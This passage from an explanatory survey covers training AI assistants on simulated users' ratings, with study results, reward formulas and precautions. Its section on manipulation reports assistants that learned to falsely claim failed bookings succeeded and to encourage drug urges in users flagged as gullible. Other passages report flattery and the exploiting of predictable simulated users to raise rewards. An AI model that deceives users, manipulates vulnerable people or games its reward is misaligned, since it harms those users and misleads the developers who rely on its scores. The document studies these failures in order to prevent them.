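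At these prices, the 1,000 simulated conversations in the correction example would cost about $18 with Gemma-31B, excluding the cost of running the assistant and any judge, and the 100 human conversations would cost about $1,100. The simulation improved the precision of the estimate by about as much as ten more human conversations, which would have cost $110. It was still good value, but it could not replace the human conversations.

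## Training assistants on the simulated user's verdict

A developer can use the verdict to train an assistant as well as to test it. The assistant holds many conversations with simulated users, the verdict on each conversation becomes the reward, and training makes the assistant more likely to respond as it did in the conversations that scored well.

Most of the recent work uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the assistant attempts the same task several times. If conversation $i$ earns reward $R_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the conversation's advantage is

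$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the simulated traveller rates four conversations 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages (each rating minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation) are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the assistant's words in the first conversation more likely and those in the last less likely. If the assistant booked a connection in the first conversation without mentioning it, training makes that more likely too.

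Training exposes flaws in a verdict much more than evaluation does. An assistant under evaluation might exploit a flaw by accident once in a few hundred conversations. In training, that conversation scores higher than the others, so the assistant can learn to exploit the flaw regularly.

### Gains with the same simulated user

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give emotional support. The reward was the simulated user's final emotion score from *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, divided by 100. After training on 500 scenarios, the model's score on that benchmark rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the much larger GPT-4o's 79.9.

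DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so this gain mainly shows that the assistant learned to earn higher scores from DeepSeek-V3. In casual conversation, which was not part of the training, the trained model scored 62.1, up from 37.8 before training. Some of the skill carried over, but the model was no longer close to GPT-4o, which scored 80.9.

Wang and colleagues checked that the assistant had not simply learned to write longer replies, but this does not rule out flattery. Praise became much more common during training, and the emotion score can't show whether a person would have found the praise comforting or hollow.

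### Gains with a different simulated user

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants with Qwen3-32B as the simulated user and tested them with GPT-4o in that role. They built eight environments, including travel planning, guessing games and a version of τ-bench, and used five for training. In most of them, a program rather than the simulated user decides whether the assistant has made progress. The best of the trained models, with eight billion parameters, averaged 0.57 across the eight environments, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4o as the assistant and 0.31 for a model four times its size without this training.

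However, the models already had some exposure to GPT-4o as a user. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained them on example conversations in which GPT-4o played both the user and the assistant.

People also played two of the guessing games with the trained models. In one, where the assistant guesses what the user is thinking of, the eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.56 with GPT-4o as the user and 0.78 with people. GPT-4o mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people gave hints. The comparison shows that people were easier partners in this game, but it included no untrained assistant, so it doesn't show that training made the assistant better for them.

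*MIMESIS* ran a stricter test in the same eight environments. It trained one assistant with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with its own simulated user, which had learned from human conversations, then tested both with nine other simulated users. The assistant trained with the *MIMESIS* user did better with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5 against 26.1. The result is unlikely to depend on the quirks of one test user, but all nine are language models, and Zerhoudi's survey results showed that models can share errors.

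### Gains with people

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wanted an assistant that asks a useful question now for the sake of a better result later. Scoring each reply on its own discourages this, because a question doesn't finish any work. They therefore score a reply by simulating the next few turns and averaging the reward over the possible continuations $F$:

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{F}\big[R_{\text{ext}} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{LLM}}\big]$$

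Here $m$ is the reply, and $R_{\text{ext}}$ measures the finished work against a reference, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem. The middle term penalises long conversations, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. $R_{\text{LLM}}$ is a judge model's score for how engaging the conversation was. The simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, continues the conversation but does not score it.

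In tests where GPT-4o-mini also played the user, training raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy in mathematics from 11.0% to 16.5% and its interactivity score in document writing from 0.46 to 0.92. In a separate study, 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model with a prompt to ask questions, or the trained model. Compared with the original, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%.

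This is good evidence that the training helps people, at least with writing, though some participants complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given. A separate test on questions about short texts had similar results. The trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) bases part of the assistant's reward on how much effort its questions require from the user. The assistant works on software bugs and web research, starting from a vague request. It earns a reward for the task, plus 0.05 if the user can answer every question from the full request. It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require more work from the user, such as reading code. A third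 part of the reward depends on following the user's preferences, for instance about when to ask questions.

On the software task, training on task success alone raised the task score from 38.6 to 56.8 but lowered the score for following preferences from 69.1 to 57.4. Training on all three parts gave nearly the same task score, 56.3, and raised the preference score to 89.3. GPT-5-Nano simulated the user in training, and the task score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1 with four other models in that role. All four were also OpenAI models, so they were not very different users.

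In a study with 33 programmers and 300 tasks, the assistant's overall rating rose from 3.45 before training to 3.75 after, close to GPT-5's 3.79, but the share of problems it fixed rose only from 70.0% to 71.0%. The trained assistant also asked people more high-effort questions than the other assistants did, although training had penalised these questions heavily and it had rarely asked them of the simulated user.

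### Changing only the simulated user

None of these human studies shows how much the choice of simulated user matters. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of the same assistant with different simulated users and keeping everything else the same. The plainest user was a model with instructions to play a person. Another was the same model after training on the user's side of WildChat, much like UserLM. Two judge models gave the rewards, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100:

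| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the WildChat user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| WildChat model | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second WildChat model, new to all the assistants | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the role-playing user would find the two assistants equally good, but tests with the other two users show a gap of almost ten points.

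Suh and colleagues then had 283 people write with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. People chose the assistant trained with the role-playing user over the untrained one 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so a 20-point gain in simulation led to no detectable improvement. They chose the assistant trained with the WildChat user 58.1% of the time (54.3% to 61.8%).

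The table also shows that even held-out users can exaggerate an assistant's improvement. With the WildChat users, the assistant trained on role-play appeared to improve by 12 points, but people saw no improvement. Those users ranked the assistants correctly but overstated the gain, perhaps because the assistant had also adapted to the judges. On a benchmark of real requests with three different judges, the role-play-trained assistant beat the untrained one only 55.4% of the time.

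Making the role-playing more realistic, with real opening messages and random personas, raised that figure to 61.3%, compared with 68.4% for the WildChat user. The human study included only the plainest version, so it can't show whether people would also have noticed the difference. Naous and colleagues likewise report that their simulated users, trained on real conversations to both talk to the assistant and rate it, produced better assistants than prompted ones did.

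*CollabLLM* trained an assistant with a role-playing user, and people did prefer that assistant on the same three kinds of writing. Different rewards may explain why this result seems to conflict with the 50.6%. Wu and colleagues compared the finished work with a reference and penalised length, while Suh and colleagues relied on the judges' opinion of the conversation. A mediocre simulated user may do less damage when part of the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The studies also used different assistants, so this is only a plausible explanation.

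### Assistants that learned to manipulate

The best-known failure predates most of this work. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on a simulated user's thumbs up or down. In one setting, the user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant can see. Users tended to rate the assistant lower when it admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea.

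In another setting, users told the assistant about urges, such as the urge to take drugs. Most users rated sound advice highly, but those whose background described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot gave high ratings when it encouraged their urges. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the assistant learned to recognise them from the background and encouraged their urges, while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of these users ($0.98^{50} = 0.36$).

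The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples to training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give false reassurance. Using a judge model to remove bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users so that manipulation would be rewarded. Their results show what training does when such users exist, but they don't measure how common such users are.

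An assistant can also exploit a simulated user without deceiving anyone. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which trains assistants to use tools, compared two simulated users, one with more varied replies than the other. With the more predictable user, the assistant learned phrasings that drew out extra hints, and its reward kept rising while its real ability declined. Making the user's replies more varied reduced the problem.

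### Does an over-disclosing user teach an assistant not to ask?

A simulated user who volunteers everything could train an assistant to stop asking questions. Suppose an assistant that knows the traveller's price limit succeeds 90% of the time, one that doesn't succeeds 30% of the time, and a question costs 0.05 of reward. Asking then earns $0.90 - 0.05 = 0.85$. If the traveller volunteers the limit with probability $v$, not asking earns

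$$0.30 + 0.60v$$

If the simulated traveller volunteers the needed information 95% of the time, an assistant that never asks for it earns 0.87. Asking earns less because it carries a penalty, so the assistant learns not to ask. If real travellers volunteer the information only 40% of the time, this assistant succeeds with 54% of them, instead of the 90% it would reach by asking. Removing the penalty hardly helps, because asking would then earn only 0.03 more in training, a difference that noise can easily hide.

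No published study seems to have tested this argument directly. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, come closest. They replaced random sentences in the simulated user's replies with the word "inaudible", so the assistant might receive "Tuesday, please" but not the noon deadline. They trained and tested assistants with complete and incomplete replies in every combination. These are the success rates for their larger model, which has four billion parameters:

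| Replies in training | τ²-Bench shop, complete | τ²-Bench shop, 40% masked | ToolWOZ bookings, complete | ToolWOZ bookings, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Complete | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Assistants trained on complete replies lost 11 to 13 points when the replies became incomplete, which fits the first half of the argument. But training on incomplete replies did not help, and neither did a prompt that made the assistant ask five times as often after a masked reply. One request at the right moment recovered much more than asking every time. Bao and colleagues had the assistant write down at each turn what it needed and what was missing, and used these notes in training to compare similar moments across conversations. This raised success with masked bookings from 74.8% to 81.5%.

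Their experiment differs from the argument because the assistant can see from the word "inaudible" that something is missing, whereas it gets no sign of a price limit that the traveller never mentions. A direct test would be to train one assistant with a simulated user who volunteers details and another with one who waits for questions, then try both assistants with real people.

A simulated user that discloses too much can also teach an assistant to ask vague questions. In early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, the assistant earned reward for each piece of information it obtained. The cooperative simulated user answered any vague question by revealing the next part of its goal, so the assistant learned to keep asking whether the user wanted to add anything else. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training.

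However, training with a stricter user can produce a worse assistant. Wang and colleagues also trained their support assistant with a user who was harder to please and more reserved about feelings and needs. Even when tested on that difficult user, this assistant scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 for the one trained with the ordinary user. They suggest that an inexperienced assistant learns little from a user who rarely rewards anything.

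A developer can check how a trained assistant gets its information, whatever the user's manner. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) audited 667 answers that a simulated user gave to each of two trained assistants. The user volunteered 1% of the details it gave one assistant and 3% of those it gave the other, so the assistants got nearly all of the details by asking.

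### Precautions

The final test should include at least one simulated user that was not used at any stage of training, including the preparatory examples, where *UserRL* used GPT-4o. This user should also be a different kind of model, preferably one trained on human conversations, because another prompted model may share the habits that the assistant has learned to exploit. The judge in the final test should also be one that was not used in training.

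When a task leaves a record, a failed check of its end state should cancel the reward, even if the user is pleased. Under this rule, a false booking confirmation would have earned no reward. The reward for successful conversations should still include the user's rating, because training on task success alone made Sun and colleagues' assistant worse at following preferences. Conversations such as the ones about drug use leave no record to check, so people should read a sample of them, selected to include the users most open to manipulation rather than purely at random.

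To show that training helps people, researchers must test both the trained and untrained assistants with people, in a trial large enough to detect the difference. Suh and colleagues collected at least 450 choices for each pair of assistants, which gave a margin of error of about four points either way. Halving that margin would take roughly 1,800 choices per pair, so small gains in simulation will often be too expensive to confirm.
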